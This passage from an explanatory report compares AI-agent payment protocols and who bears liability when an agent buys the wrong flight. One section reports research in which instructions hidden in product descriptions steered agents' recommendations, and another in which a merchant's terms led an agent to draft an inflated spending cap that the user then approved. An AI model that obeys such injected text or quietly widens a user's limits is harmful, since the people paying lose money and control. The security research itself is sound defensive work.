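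A card network that received the Payment Mandate would see 460 euros, the airline's name and a hash, but no mention of Lisbon or Saturday. This partly answers the privacy objection to identifying Ana everywhere. In a dispute, an adjudicator can use the hash to match the two mandates. Her bank may see less than the network, because AP2 permits but doesn't require sharing the Payment Mandate with the card's issuer.

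### With the user present

Only in this mode does Ana approve the exact basket:

1. The travel agent puts together a basket with the airline, and the airline signs it.
2. The travel agent selects one of Ana's cards, drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana what she is buying and what it costs. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
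4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The airline verifies the Checkout Mandate against the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. It then issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the airline issues one for the order.

The key used in step 3 depends on which of two arrangements the companies choose. In one, an organization independent of the agent has given Ana a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key, and the airline and the wallet trust the provider to have asked Ana. The documentation calls the mandate user-signed in both cases.

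The difference would matter in a dispute between Ana and the provider. Under the second arrangement, the signature proves that the provider vouched for her approval. The airline can hold the provider to that statement, but the signature is weaker evidence against Ana, since the provider could have signed without asking her.

With either key, the travel agent's mistake would have appeared on the screen as a Saturday flight for 460 euros. If Ana confirmed the purchase without reading the screen, the 2025 specification would class the case as a mispick that the user approved, with her signature as the main evidence. The specification's table of such cases is only a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules.

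According to the version 0.2 text, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this whole flow. If Ana is already looking at the basket, the airline could send her to its own payment page. AP2's mandates add more when she isn't present.

### With the user absent

Ana approves open mandates on the trusted surface, then leaves. The travel agent finds a flight, writes closed mandates for it and signs them with its own key. Each open mandate contains the matching public key, so another agent that obtained a copy couldn't use it. The credential provider and the airline receive the open and closed mandates together, and MUST check that the purchase meets every condition Ana approved.

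For the Lisbon flight, the open mandates might look like this. The values are invented, and the outer layer with the signature is left out:

```json
{"vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
    "allowed": [{"id": "airline", "name": "Example Airline"}]},
   {"type": "checkout.line_items",
    "items": [{"id": "flight", "quantity": 1,
      "acceptable_items": [
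        {"id": "BER-LIS-ECONOMY",
         "title": "Berlin-Lisbon, weekend of 16 October"}]}]}],
 "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}},
 "iat": 1791200100, "exp": 1791286500}
```

```json
{"vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 39999},
   {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{"id": "airline", "name": "Example Airline"}]},
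   {"type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the mandate above)"}],
 "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}},
 "iat": 1791200100, "exp": 1791286500}
```

`cnf` holds the travel agent's public key, and `iat` and `exp` are the creation and expiry times, here 24 hours apart. The maximum is 39,999 cents because Ana said "under 400 euros" and a purchase at exactly the maximum is allowed.

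The definition of this constraint requires whole cents, but the short example below it shows a maximum of `100.50`, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed the example and wrote `400.00` to mean 400 euros would authorize only four euros under the definition. Conversely, a verifier that interpreted amounts as euros would treat `39999` (€399.99) as permission to spend almost €40,000.

The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, so the airline's checkout software doesn't need to receive it. This probably helps Ana, because an airline that knew her limit might offer her a fare just below it, at 399 euros. In version 0.1, the agent sent the merchant the whole Intent Mandate, including the budget. The new arrangement helps less if the airline processes its own payments.

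AP2 also lets the agent reveal only the relevant parts of an open mandate. If Ana had approved three airlines, each would learn only that it was on the list.

### One breach caught and one missed

Suppose the travel agent finds only Saturday flights and tries to buy one of them.

| Check | Saturday, 450 euros | Saturday, 390 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Airline on the list | Pass | Pass |
| Item identifier `BER-LIS-ECONOMY` | Pass | Pass |
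| One ticket | Pass | Pass |
| No more than 399.99 euros | Fail | Pass |
| Before the mandate expires | Pass | Pass |
| Result | No payment credential, and a signed receipt with an error | Ana owns a Saturday ticket |

The credential provider catches the 450-euro purchase before anyone charges the card. It would have caught Ana's actual 460-euro ticket the same way, because of the price rather than the day.

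The 390-euro ticket passes the software's check because AP2 has no constraint for a route or travel date. The software compares the item's identifier, and this airline uses one identifier for every economy seat from Berlin to Lisbon. The title is meant for human readers, but it wouldn't help much here because the travel agent changed "Friday 16 October" to "weekend of 16 October", which includes Saturday the 17th. An adjudicator reading the mandate months later would have little reason to call the purchase a breach.

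An airline could avoid this by giving each flight on each day its own identifier. The check would then enforce the date, but the travel agent would have to list every acceptable flight before Ana left, and a flight added later wouldn't qualify. AP2's `payment.execution_date` constraint limits when the payment happens. If a developer mistook it for the travel date, the payment would have to happen on the day Ana planned to fly, and the date of the flight itself would still be unchecked.

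Airlines could also agree on a new constraint for travel dates. AP2 allows this if somebody defines its name, fields and how to evaluate it. A verifier that doesn't recognize a constraint MUST treat it as failed, so an older system would refuse the purchase instead of ignoring the date. The system could then return an error that brings Ana back to approve the exact flight.

A careful merchant can ask for the same thing without a new constraint. In an example from the 2025 specification, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage for up to $1,000. If three kinds of seat fit, the merchant may ask her to choose, or may sell her the cheapest. A merchant that cares more about lost sales than returns might not ask.

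### What the protocol requires and leaves out

These verdicts are for version 0.2. They bind only companies that adopt AP2, which neither MCP nor A2A requires.

| Matter | Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures and constraints before a sale or payment | Required | The merchant and the credential provider MUST do this |
| Approval on a screen that doesn't depend on a language model | Required | The trusted surface MUST be non-agentic |
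| Signed receipts, including for refusals | Required | The merchant and the payment processor MUST return them |
| A short expiry time | Optional | RECOMMENDED for open mandates |
| A way for the user to manage active mandates | Optional | The shopping agent SHOULD provide one |
| Refusing a second purchase under the same mandate | Optional | The credential provider, network or processor MAY refuse |
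| Key storage | Left to implementers | An agent provider MUST keep its signing key away from the agent, by whatever method it chooses |
| The agent's identity | Left to implementers | A matter for the commerce protocol around AP2 |
| Keeping and retrieving evidence | Left to implementers | Out of scope |
| Telling verifiers that the user has withdrawn a mandate | Absent | No message for it |
| Passing a mandate on to another agent | Absent | Possible in concept, but out of scope |
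| Proof that the agent understood the user | Absent | The agent's interpretation is out of scope |

The receipts provide more accountability than anything in MCP or A2A. Each contains a hash of the closed mandate it answers, so the airline can't easily deny having accepted an order. If the travel agent tried the 450-euro ticket first, there would also be a signed record of the refusal. A receipt for a successful order shows that the airline accepted it, but not that Ana took the flight.

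Under AP2, the shopping agent MUST NOT use a mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule against double purchases is weaker than its wording suggests, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, and the companies that could enforce the rule MAY do so but don't have to. Repeat purchases under a budget are the exception, since checking the budget requires adding up what the agent has already spent.

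Withdrawal is a problem for the same reason. If Ana changes her mind after an hour, a travel agent that works properly can delete her mandates, but a faulty one could keep using them for another 23 hours, because AP2 doesn't seem to give her a way to warn the airline or the wallet. She could ask the wallet to block her card, but that would also stop her other payments with it. The main protection is therefore the mandate's expiry time, which is one hour in the specification's examples, but the expiry field is optional.

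AP2 deliberately leaves agent identity open, because it was designed to limit what an agent can do without having to trust it. A verifier can use the key in an open mandate to confirm that the agent asking to pay is the one Ana authorized, which `clientInfo` in MCP can't show, but the key doesn't identify the company behind the agent. The version 0.1 extension for A2A requires an agent to declare its AP2 role in its Agent Card, but the agent makes that declaration itself.

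The missing rule on delegation creates a problem in Ana's chain. If her mandate named the assistant's key, the travel agent couldn't use that mandate to sign a purchase. Either the assistant would have to make the payment, or the travel agent would have to present its own mandate to Ana for approval. AP2 doesn't specify how the travel agent would reach her through the assistant, or how the assistant could pass on a narrower permission.

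Version 0.2 also removes the prompt playback that the 2025 version included. Ana's request now appears only as the constraints that the travel agent drafted. An investigator still needs the assistant operator's log to find out that she asked for Friday.

### Tests and security analyses

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether misleading text could influence purchases under version 0.1. They built a user-present system of four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. There were ten trials in each of three conditions:

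| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal product descriptions | The system never ranked an irrelevant product first |
| A merchant hides instructions in a product description | Its product came first in all 10 trials, and in 6 of them this clearly contradicted the request |
| A user asks for other customers' stored details | The system exposed another account's data in 2 trials and made partial attempts in 3 more |

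The mandates stayed valid throughout because the manipulation happened before anyone signed. The product-ranking result is strong for such a small test, but the test covered one model and one request, used software the researchers built themselves, and measured the agent's recommendations rather than people's purchases. A user who was present would still see the shoes before paying, but might not notice that better ones existed.

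The figure for exposed data is much less certain, because two cases in ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent. The figure also reflects how this system controlled access to customer records more than it reflects the effect of mandates.

A genuine mandate can also be misused later. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examines replay, in which somebody reuses a valid mandate, and failures to tie a mandate to its proper context. According to the paper, AP2 already had signatures, key binding and expiry times, but agents use mandates outside any continuing session with the user. Version 0.2 of AP2 then added defenses against replay.

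Aviv and colleagues made the broadest analysis, and the only one of these that covers the whole of version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and sorted them by what each one damages:

| Family | Threats | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | The mandate doesn't match what the user wanted |
| Authority spoofing | 9 | Verifiers credit a decision to the wrong party |
| Supply chain and roots of trust | 13 | A company runs or trusts software it shouldn't |
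| State binding | 9 | A valid approval gets attached to the wrong moment or transaction |
| Accountability failures | 7 | Evidence is missing, or hides who was responsible |

The last group includes deletion rules that destroy evidence before a dispute, and marketplaces that hide the actual seller. If Ana bought through a travel marketplace, her mandate might name only the marketplace, even if a reseller had set the fare.

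Eight of the 48 threats scored "High" in at least one type of system. The score averages a standard severity rating with a second rating for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and memory, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations. For misleading content that reaches an agent before signing, the calculation is:

0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 ≈ 7.2

The second rating is a sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Lowering one factor by half a point would bring this threat's score down to 6.9, which is "Medium", because "High" starts at 7.0. The scores assume the companies have no protections in place. They are a reasonable guide to what developers should look at first, but not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed.

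The demonstrations are better evidence. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. In one scenario, a user wants a camera for at most 50 dollars and won't be present for the purchase. An earlier software change has made the agent less strict about limits. The merchant's terms suggest that the purchase needs headroom, so the agent drafts a mandate with a ceiling of 80 dollars and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees the 80 dollars described as headroom and approves. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and every signature and constraint is valid.

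Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out when a mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a ceiling above the limit the user gave. To reject such a ceiling, the surface would need to get the user's limit from a source other than the agent, for example by having the user type it in. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, a paper from September 2026, also proposes a defense for AP2 against this kind of manipulation.

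### Authorized purchases and good ones

Even without an attacker, an agent can do its job badly within the limits, as Tomašev and colleagues conclude in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They credit AP2 with an audit trail but find no check on the quality of execution. Suppose the travel agent searched carelessly and bought a Friday flight for 390 euros when there was one for 290. The mandates and receipts would be in order, but none of them would show that Ana had overpaid by 100 euros.

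According to AP2's security notes, an agent may choose poorly, and the constraints are meant to limit the damage. That division of work seems sensible, because a wallet or payment processor cannot judge whether a flight was a good choice. But the constraints protect Ana only if they are the ones she meant. In the camera scenario, the merchant had changed the cap, and the user's approval made the change valid.

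## Payment tokens, stablecoin payments and card-network credentials

AP2's mandates record what a user approved, but most other payment schemes for agents do less. One limits what a seller can charge, another moves money without an account, and a third lets a shop check that an agent belongs to a known company. In a dispute over the Saturday ticket, the airline and Ana's bank would have to rely on whatever evidence the scheme produced.

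### A token for one checkout

The Agentic Commerce Protocol appeared in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now names Meta as a third builder and 2026-04-17 as the latest version. Suppose Ana's assistant uses it to buy directly from the airline:

1. The assistant opens a checkout session on the airline's server, which returns the items and the total.
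2. Ana reviews the checkout in the assistant's app and chooses a card.
3. The assistant's company sends the card details to the airline's payment provider, along with a set of limits called the allowance.
4. The provider stores the card and returns a token.
5. The assistant gives the token to the airline, which charges the card through the provider.

For the Saturday ticket, the allowance might look like this (the values are invented):

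```json
{"reason": "one_time",
 "max_amount": 46000, "currency": "eur",
 "merchant_id": "example_airline",
 "checkout_session_id": "cs_123",
 "expires_at": "2026-10-05T12:05:00Z"}
```

Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires all six fields and accepts only `one_time` as the reason. The protocol's *Architecture* makes the payment provider responsible for enforcing the limits, so a hotel that obtained the token couldn't use it, and the airline couldn't use it after 12:05.

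But the maximum is 460 euros, not 400. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* gives the checkout total as its example of a maximum amount, and Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* also has the agent match the maximum to the total. The cap stops the airline from charging 500 euros for a 460-euro ticket, but the assistant can still accept a price that Ana had ruled out because the allowance doesn't include her own limit.

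The token is also tied to a session rather than to a particular basket. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout*, an update can replace the whole list of items without changing the session's identifier. If someone swapped a Friday ticket for a Saturday one at the same price, the allowance would still match, whereas in AP2 the hash of the basket would change.

The airline remains the merchant of record, the business that sells the ticket and is responsible for the payment. OpenAI's specification leaves refunds and chargebacks with the merchant and its payment provider. So if Ana disputes the charge, her claim goes to the airline first, even if the assistant misread the date.

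### What the airline could show about the token

The checkout session has fields for the buyer's name, email address and phone number, but the assistant fills them in. An API key shows which company sent the request. The signature header is optional, and neither the allowance nor the checkout has a field for Ana's signature. If she denies pressing "buy", the best evidence is in the assistant operator's own logs.

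Stripe's implementation, the Shared Payment Token, also lets the seller see the business profile of the agent that issued the token, the token's limits, the amount charged so far, and whether the token has expired, reached its limit or been revoked (*The Shared Payment Granted Token object*). A business profile at a payment company is much better evidence of who operates an agent than a name like "travel-agent 3.2".

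The airline also reports new orders and later changes, including refunds, to the assistant's company. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* requires an HMAC signature on these reports. Either company could have produced the signature, so it wouldn't settle a dispute between them.

The assistant can cancel a checkout session until the airline completes it. After that, trying to cancel returns an error. The assistant can also revoke a Shared Payment Token at any time, after which the seller can't start a payment with it, and Stripe notifies both sides. Ana can't do either herself. Stripe's *Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API* (2026) describes how the agent's company or the seller can end their whole agreement, which also ends the seller's access to the agent's tokens.

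The protocol handles a lost connection better than MCP does. A client can optionally attach an idempotency key to a request, and trying to complete the same session twice returns an error.

Few people have bought anything this way. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) cites a Walmart executive who said that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of those that required a click through to Walmart's site. In March 2026 OpenAI made Instant Checkout a lower priority and, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reported, extended the protocol to feed product catalogs into ChatGPT instead. Lumar's *ACP* (2026) rated adoption in November as at the early pilot stage and receding. Lumar's probe on 5 October had found no merchant or platform publishing the file that lets agents discover support for the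 protocol. Stripe and other providers still offer the payment token.

### Paying inside a web request

Coinbase published x402 in 2025 for payments between programs. It takes its name from HTTP status code 402, "payment required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anybody used. Payment is typically in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. Polygon's *How it works* sets out the exchange, and x402, the project's own site, gives the header names that version 2 introduced. If the airline sold tickets this way, the purchase would go as follows:

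1. The travel agent requests the ticket.
2. The airline's server answers with status 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header, which contains the price and the terms of payment.
3. The travel agent signs a transfer with its wallet's private key and repeats the request with the signed transfer in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header.
4. The server checks the signature, either itself or through a facilitator, a company that verifies and settles such payments.
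5. The transfer goes onto a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the server returns the ticket with a receipt in a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header.

The travel agent needs no account with the airline and no contract. The standard form of the signed transfer has six fields, which Fireblocks, a company that sells software for holding digital assets, lists in its developer guide. At the exchange rate used for the AIP token above, 460 euros is 517.50 dollars, and the dollar stablecoin USDC counts in millionths:

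```json
{"from": "(travel agent's wallet)",
 "to": "(airline's wallet)",
 "value": "517500000",
 "validAfter": "1791200100",
 "validBefore": "1791200165",
 "nonce": "(random number, usable once)"}
```

This is strong evidence that somebody with the wallet's key paid the airline 517.50 dollars, and anyone can check it on the ledger years later without asking either company. It is close to worthless as evidence about Ana. According to PayAI, which publishes a copy of the specification, the settlement response includes success or failure, the transaction's identifier, the network and the payer's wallet address. The address doesn't identify anyone by name, and the wallet here probably belongs to the travel company. The six signed fields also leave out what the payment was for, so the airline has to use its own records to match the transfer to a ticket.

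The signed amount is exact, and the airline can't take more. But no field records the maximum Ana was willing to pay. The travel company could set a spending limit in its wallet software, but the airline wouldn't see it. Fireblocks also lists a form of payment that contains a delegation from another account. The delegation could show that one wallet acted with another's permission, though both would still be identified only by their addresses.

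The payment can be stopped only until the transfer settles, which usually takes seconds. After that, x402 has no way to reverse it. The airline can choose to return the money in a second transfer, but no bank or card network can force it to. Some facilitators add a check before submitting a transfer. Circle, which issues USDC, screens both parties, which may block a known criminal but won't catch a flight booked for the wrong date.

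These gaps matter less for the payments that x402 suits best. Circle offers a version for amounts below one cent, such as the price of a single data request, where a dispute procedure would cost far more than the payment. x402 is poorly suited to buying an airline ticket unless the airline and the travel company have a separate agreement about mistakes.

### A signature that shows which agent is calling

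Shops have blocked automated visitors for years, and a legitimate shopping agent looks much like a hostile one. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that the usual clues, the browser name and the network address, are easy to fake. Visa's October 2025 Trusted Agent Protocol replaces them with a digital signature.

An approved agent signs its web requests with a private key. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the merchant puts together the text that the agent should have signed, using parts of the request it received, and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes a registry of approved agents that merchants check against, and three kinds of information that an agent sends:

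| Information | What it would tell the airline |
|---|---|
| Agent intent | The agent is trusted, and wants to look at products or buy one |
| Consumer recognition | Whether the customer already has an account with the airline |
| Payment information | Optional data for the checkout |

"Intent" here means the agent's purpose in visiting the site, not Ana's instruction. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, an outside summary, notes that the agent signs the consumer and payment parts with the same key it uses to sign the request. The airline therefore receives only the travel agent's statements about Ana, without anything signed by Ana herself.

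A signed request can still be useful evidence. If the signature covers the part of the request with the travel date, the travel company can hardly deny that its agent asked for Saturday. An investigator would then know that the mistake happened at the travel company's agent or earlier. The airline has to store the request and the public key for this to work.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets no spending limit and has no message for stopping or reversing a purchase. Payment goes through the card system as usual. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that the first specifications apply only to Visa's network, although Visa is working with Coinbase on compatibility with x402.

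### Mastercard's tokens and the signed instruction

Mastercard splits the work between two schemes, one of which, Agent Pay, deals with the agent and the card. According to Legal Context Protocol, the company behind an agent registers through a process called Know Your Agent, and the agent then pays with an "agentic token", a substitute card number that the network issues. A changing security code lets a shop accept the token through its ordinary card fields. Stripe can obtain such tokens for an agent from either Mastercard or Visa. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, a Stripe manager says that each of these tokens fits the customer's intent and works with many sellers, whereas a Shared Payment Token works with one.

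An agentic token tells the bank that a registered agent is paying. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to show what the user asked for. Ecommerce Guide's *Agentic commerce protocols* dates its publication to 5 March 2026, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes it as aligned with AP2. It is a chain of signed credentials in three layers:

| Layer | Who signs | What it establishes |
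|---|---|---|
| Identity | The bank that issued the card | This person holds this card. The credential lasts about a year |
| Intent | The user | What the agent may buy, with constraints such as bounds on the amount |
| Action | The agent | What it then did with the merchant |

This is the only scheme in this section in which Ana's bank vouches for her and she signs her own limit. If the bank saw a limit of 400 euros and a charge of 460, it could refuse the payment and later prove why. The Friday condition is less certain, as it was with AP2.

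According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent also limits a merchant, a bank and a dispute service to the data each needs, and no party sees the full record. In a dispute, somebody would have to combine their data.

It is hard to tell how widely the scheme is used. Mastercard's own description of the project labels the specification a draft, version 0.1. Its guide for merchants, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, lists the scheme among products that are "now live or in advanced standardization", a phrase too vague to show whether it is in use. Agent Pay is further along. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* mentions a live payment by an AI agent that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed in March 2026 and described as Europe's first within a regulated banking framework. A single payment is only a demonstration and does not establish regular use. PYMNTS's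 *Mastercard* (2026) quotes a Mastercard executive as saying in September 2026 that consumers who shop with agents are "definitely stopping at the recommendations".

### The Saturday ticket under each scheme

Suppose Ana's instruction was the same each time, and that the agent tried to buy the 460-euro ticket.

| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | x402 | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent |
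|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originator identified | Name and contact details, as the assistant gave them | No. A wallet address only | Perhaps her airline account, on the agent's word | Yes, through her bank's credential |
| Limit enforced, and by whom | The checkout total of 460 euros, by the payment provider | The exact signed amount, by the stablecoin's software | None | 400 euros, by a party that checks the signed constraints |
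| Way to stop | The assistant cancels the session or revokes the token | Almost none once the agent has signed | None in the protocol. The bank can block the card | The bank can suspend the agent's token |
| Way to reverse | Refund or chargeback | A second transfer, if the airline agrees | Refund or chargeback | Refund or chargeback |
| Record kept | Checkout session, use of the token, order reports | Public ledger entry with both wallets and the amount | The agent's signed request, if the airline stores it | Signed chain from the bank's credential to the purchase |
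| Result | Sold, if Ana confirms the checkout | Sold | Sold | Refused, because of the price |

The schemes can also be combined. A travel agent could identify itself with Visa's signature and pay with a capped token. The airline would then have good evidence about the agent and the amount, but none about what Ana wanted.

### Who pays for the mistake in the United States

A chargeback is the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment. The cardholder complains to her bank, the bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant can contest this with evidence. Under both the law and the network rules, the outcome depends largely on whether the cardholder authorized the payment, and both were written with human buyers in mind.

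If Ana lived in Boston and paid with a debit card, Regulation E would apply. It defines a transfer as unauthorized if another person started it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). Ana never gave authority for 460 euros, which seems to favor her, but the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the means of access to her account. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, concludes that if a consumer gives an agent her credentials, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorized, even those outside the scope she intended.

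The exclusion ends once Ana has told her bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. In the timeline of her cancellation, she pressed stop in the assistant's app at 40 seconds, but neither protocol sends that message to her bank. A faulty second purchase at 60 seconds might therefore still count as authorized. However, the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, class payments made with stolen or fraudulently obtained credentials as unauthorized.

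Lawyers disagree about how settled the split of liability between customers and banks is. Goodwin considers it clear enough, but Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for contesting chargebacks, sees one reason for doubt in Regulation E, which doesn't establish whether an agent counts as a "person". This doubt may not help Ana much, because if the agent is only a tool, a court could conclude that she made the payment herself.

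Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a purchase as authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists if Ana's own conduct gave others good reason to think the agent could act for her, and connecting it to her card probably does. US law also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects merchants rather than banks to bear the loss in these cases. That sounds right for a wrong pair of shoes, but the airline would answer that it agreed to a Saturday flight and is ready to provide one.

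Businesses have less protection. Under state laws on wire transfers and commercial payment orders, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorized it.

### The European rules

Ana lives in Berlin, where the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) applies. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Ana's bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, although she may have to bear up to 50 euros if somebody used a lost or stolen card. The bank has to prove that she authorized the payment, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough.

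For most online payments, the bank must also apply strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, and ties them to the exact amount and payee. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that an authenticated payment moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the card's issuer. If Ana's bank had asked her to approve 460 euros to the airline, she could have noticed the price. The approval wouldn't have shown her the day of the flight, and after approving the payment she could hardly claim it was unauthorized.

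If she is absent, nobody can supply the fingerprint. The companies then have to rely on an earlier authentication or an exemption, and it is unclear whether "book me a flight" counts as consent to a particular charge made hours later. Some agent payment tools don't support the step. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token*, which describes the company's version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's token, rules out 3DS, the card networks' system for authenticating buyers online. An airline that used this token couldn't count on the shift in liability.

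PSD2 also includes a refund right that fits Ana's case. A payer has eight weeks to request a refund of an authorized payment made through the payee, such as a card payment, if she didn't authorize an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. Ana's instruction to spend less than 400 euros doesn't specify an exact amount, and 460 is more than she expected. Her bank could reply that it never saw the instruction, and she would then have to prove she gave it, perhaps with the assistant's log or a signed mandate. The refund right wouldn't help with a Saturday ticket for 390 euros. Neither would the 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases, because EU law excludes passenger transport from it.

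### A purchase she permitted but did not want

The 390-euro Saturday ticket is the hard case everywhere because nobody stole anything, the agent had permission to buy flights, the price was within the limit, and the airline will fly the buyer to Lisbon. Wagner and Mushahwar use a similar example in *Who Said 'Buy'?*, where a consumer asks for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair she would never have chosen. They expect such disputes to depend on whether anyone can prove what the consumer authorized the agent to do.

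| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card | Bank, if she reports it promptly | Bank or merchant, beyond 50 dollars at most | Bank or merchant, usually beyond 50 euros |
| The agent spent more than she allowed | Probably Ana | Probably Ana, unless she can dispute the service | Unsettled. She may have a refund right |
| The agent stayed within her limits but chose badly | Ana | Ana, or the merchant if it accepts a return | Ana, or the merchant if she has a right to withdraw |

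The table shows who bears the loss first. Ana or the airline could then try to recover it from the company that ran the agent. Goodwin considers the dispute between the user and the agent's provider the real risk, because payment law doesn't resolve it. The outcome depends on general contract law and the provider's terms of service, which the provider can write to exclude most claims.

Consumers and merchants have incompatible expectations about liability. In the PYMNTS interview, the chief executive said that consumers assume they are protected whatever happens, while merchants want whoever supplied the agent to be liable. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, finds arguments for holding the consumer, the agent's company or the merchant responsible, but no definitive ruling on which of them is. He also says that dishonest customers could blame an agent for a purchase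 they regret.

Merchants may also find it harder to contest fraud claims. Mekkaoui describes a Visa rule that lets a merchant defeat a claim by showing earlier undisputed purchases from the same device or network address. If the travel agent's servers place the orders, thousands of customers share those addresses, and a match is weak evidence that the order was Ana's. Chargebacks911 warned in 2026 that the card networks had launched agent payments without matching dispute procedures. The gap is real, though the company sells dispute services and has an obvious interest in the warning.

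### Rules and promises made in 2026

Visa has gone furthest with formal rules. It released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, which reproduces the Goodwin alert, summarizes what a company that lets users pay through agents has to do under Visa's rules:

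- register with the network
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce controls that reflect the scope of what the user delegated
- preserve records and details of each transaction.

These duties come closer to answering Ana's four questions than anything in MCP or A2A, and Visa can fine companies that ignore them. But they bind only members of a card network, and compliance doesn't protect a provider from a customer who sues because the provider's agent exceeded her instructions.

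Regulators have issued little guidance on AI agents. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on them. Chargeflow also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at a Reuters event on 25 September that it was too early for new laws on AI agents. He warned companies not to use agents to shield themselves from blame, and said audit trails can show what really happened. His remarks have no legal force, but they suggest which evidence his agency would ask for.

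In April 2026, American Express promised to cover some of the loss from agents' errors by protecting cardholders against the resulting charges. On 13 October it introduced a framework called Intent Intelligence, described in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer approves an instruction with limits such as the merchant and a maximum budget. American Express then issues an identifier and a token that proves the instruction, and the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential. The issuer therefore knows what the customer asked for before the agent buys anything, which AP2 doesn't guarantee.

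Both are only plans for now. The framework had no live integrations when it appeared, and the company says it will offer the protection "in the future". The protection will apply only to registered agents that submitted the customer's authenticated instruction, and only after the customer has tried to return the purchase where possible. Claims may also fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

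Ana's limit of 400 euros would easily pass that test. Her choice of Friday would also pass if the agent had included the date in the instruction she approved. If she had asked for "a good flight at the weekend", she would probably have to keep the ticket.

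## Whether the protocols should require accountability

Visa can fine a company that ignores its rules for agent payments, because the members of its network have agreed to follow them. If a company ignores a requirement marked MUST in the MCP or A2A specification, the maintainers can do little more than say that its software doesn't conform. People who study the protocols disagree about whether more of these requirements would help, and much of the disagreement is about factual assumptions that researchers have started to test.

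### Three positions

The maintainers want to keep the protocols minimal. The Model Context Protocol release-candidate post promotes a core that runs on ordinary web infrastructure, with authorization that follows how companies already deploy OAuth and OpenID Connect. New capabilities start as optional extensions and can stabilize there "before, if ever, moving into the specification". Similarly, A2A's designers kept identity in HTTP headers because companies already run systems for it. Xiong and colleagues defend this limited role for MCP. They regard the protocol as necessary for interoperability but not as a complete governance solution, because a tool's description can't guarantee that a particular call is authorized or safe. The host application has to check that with its own controls.

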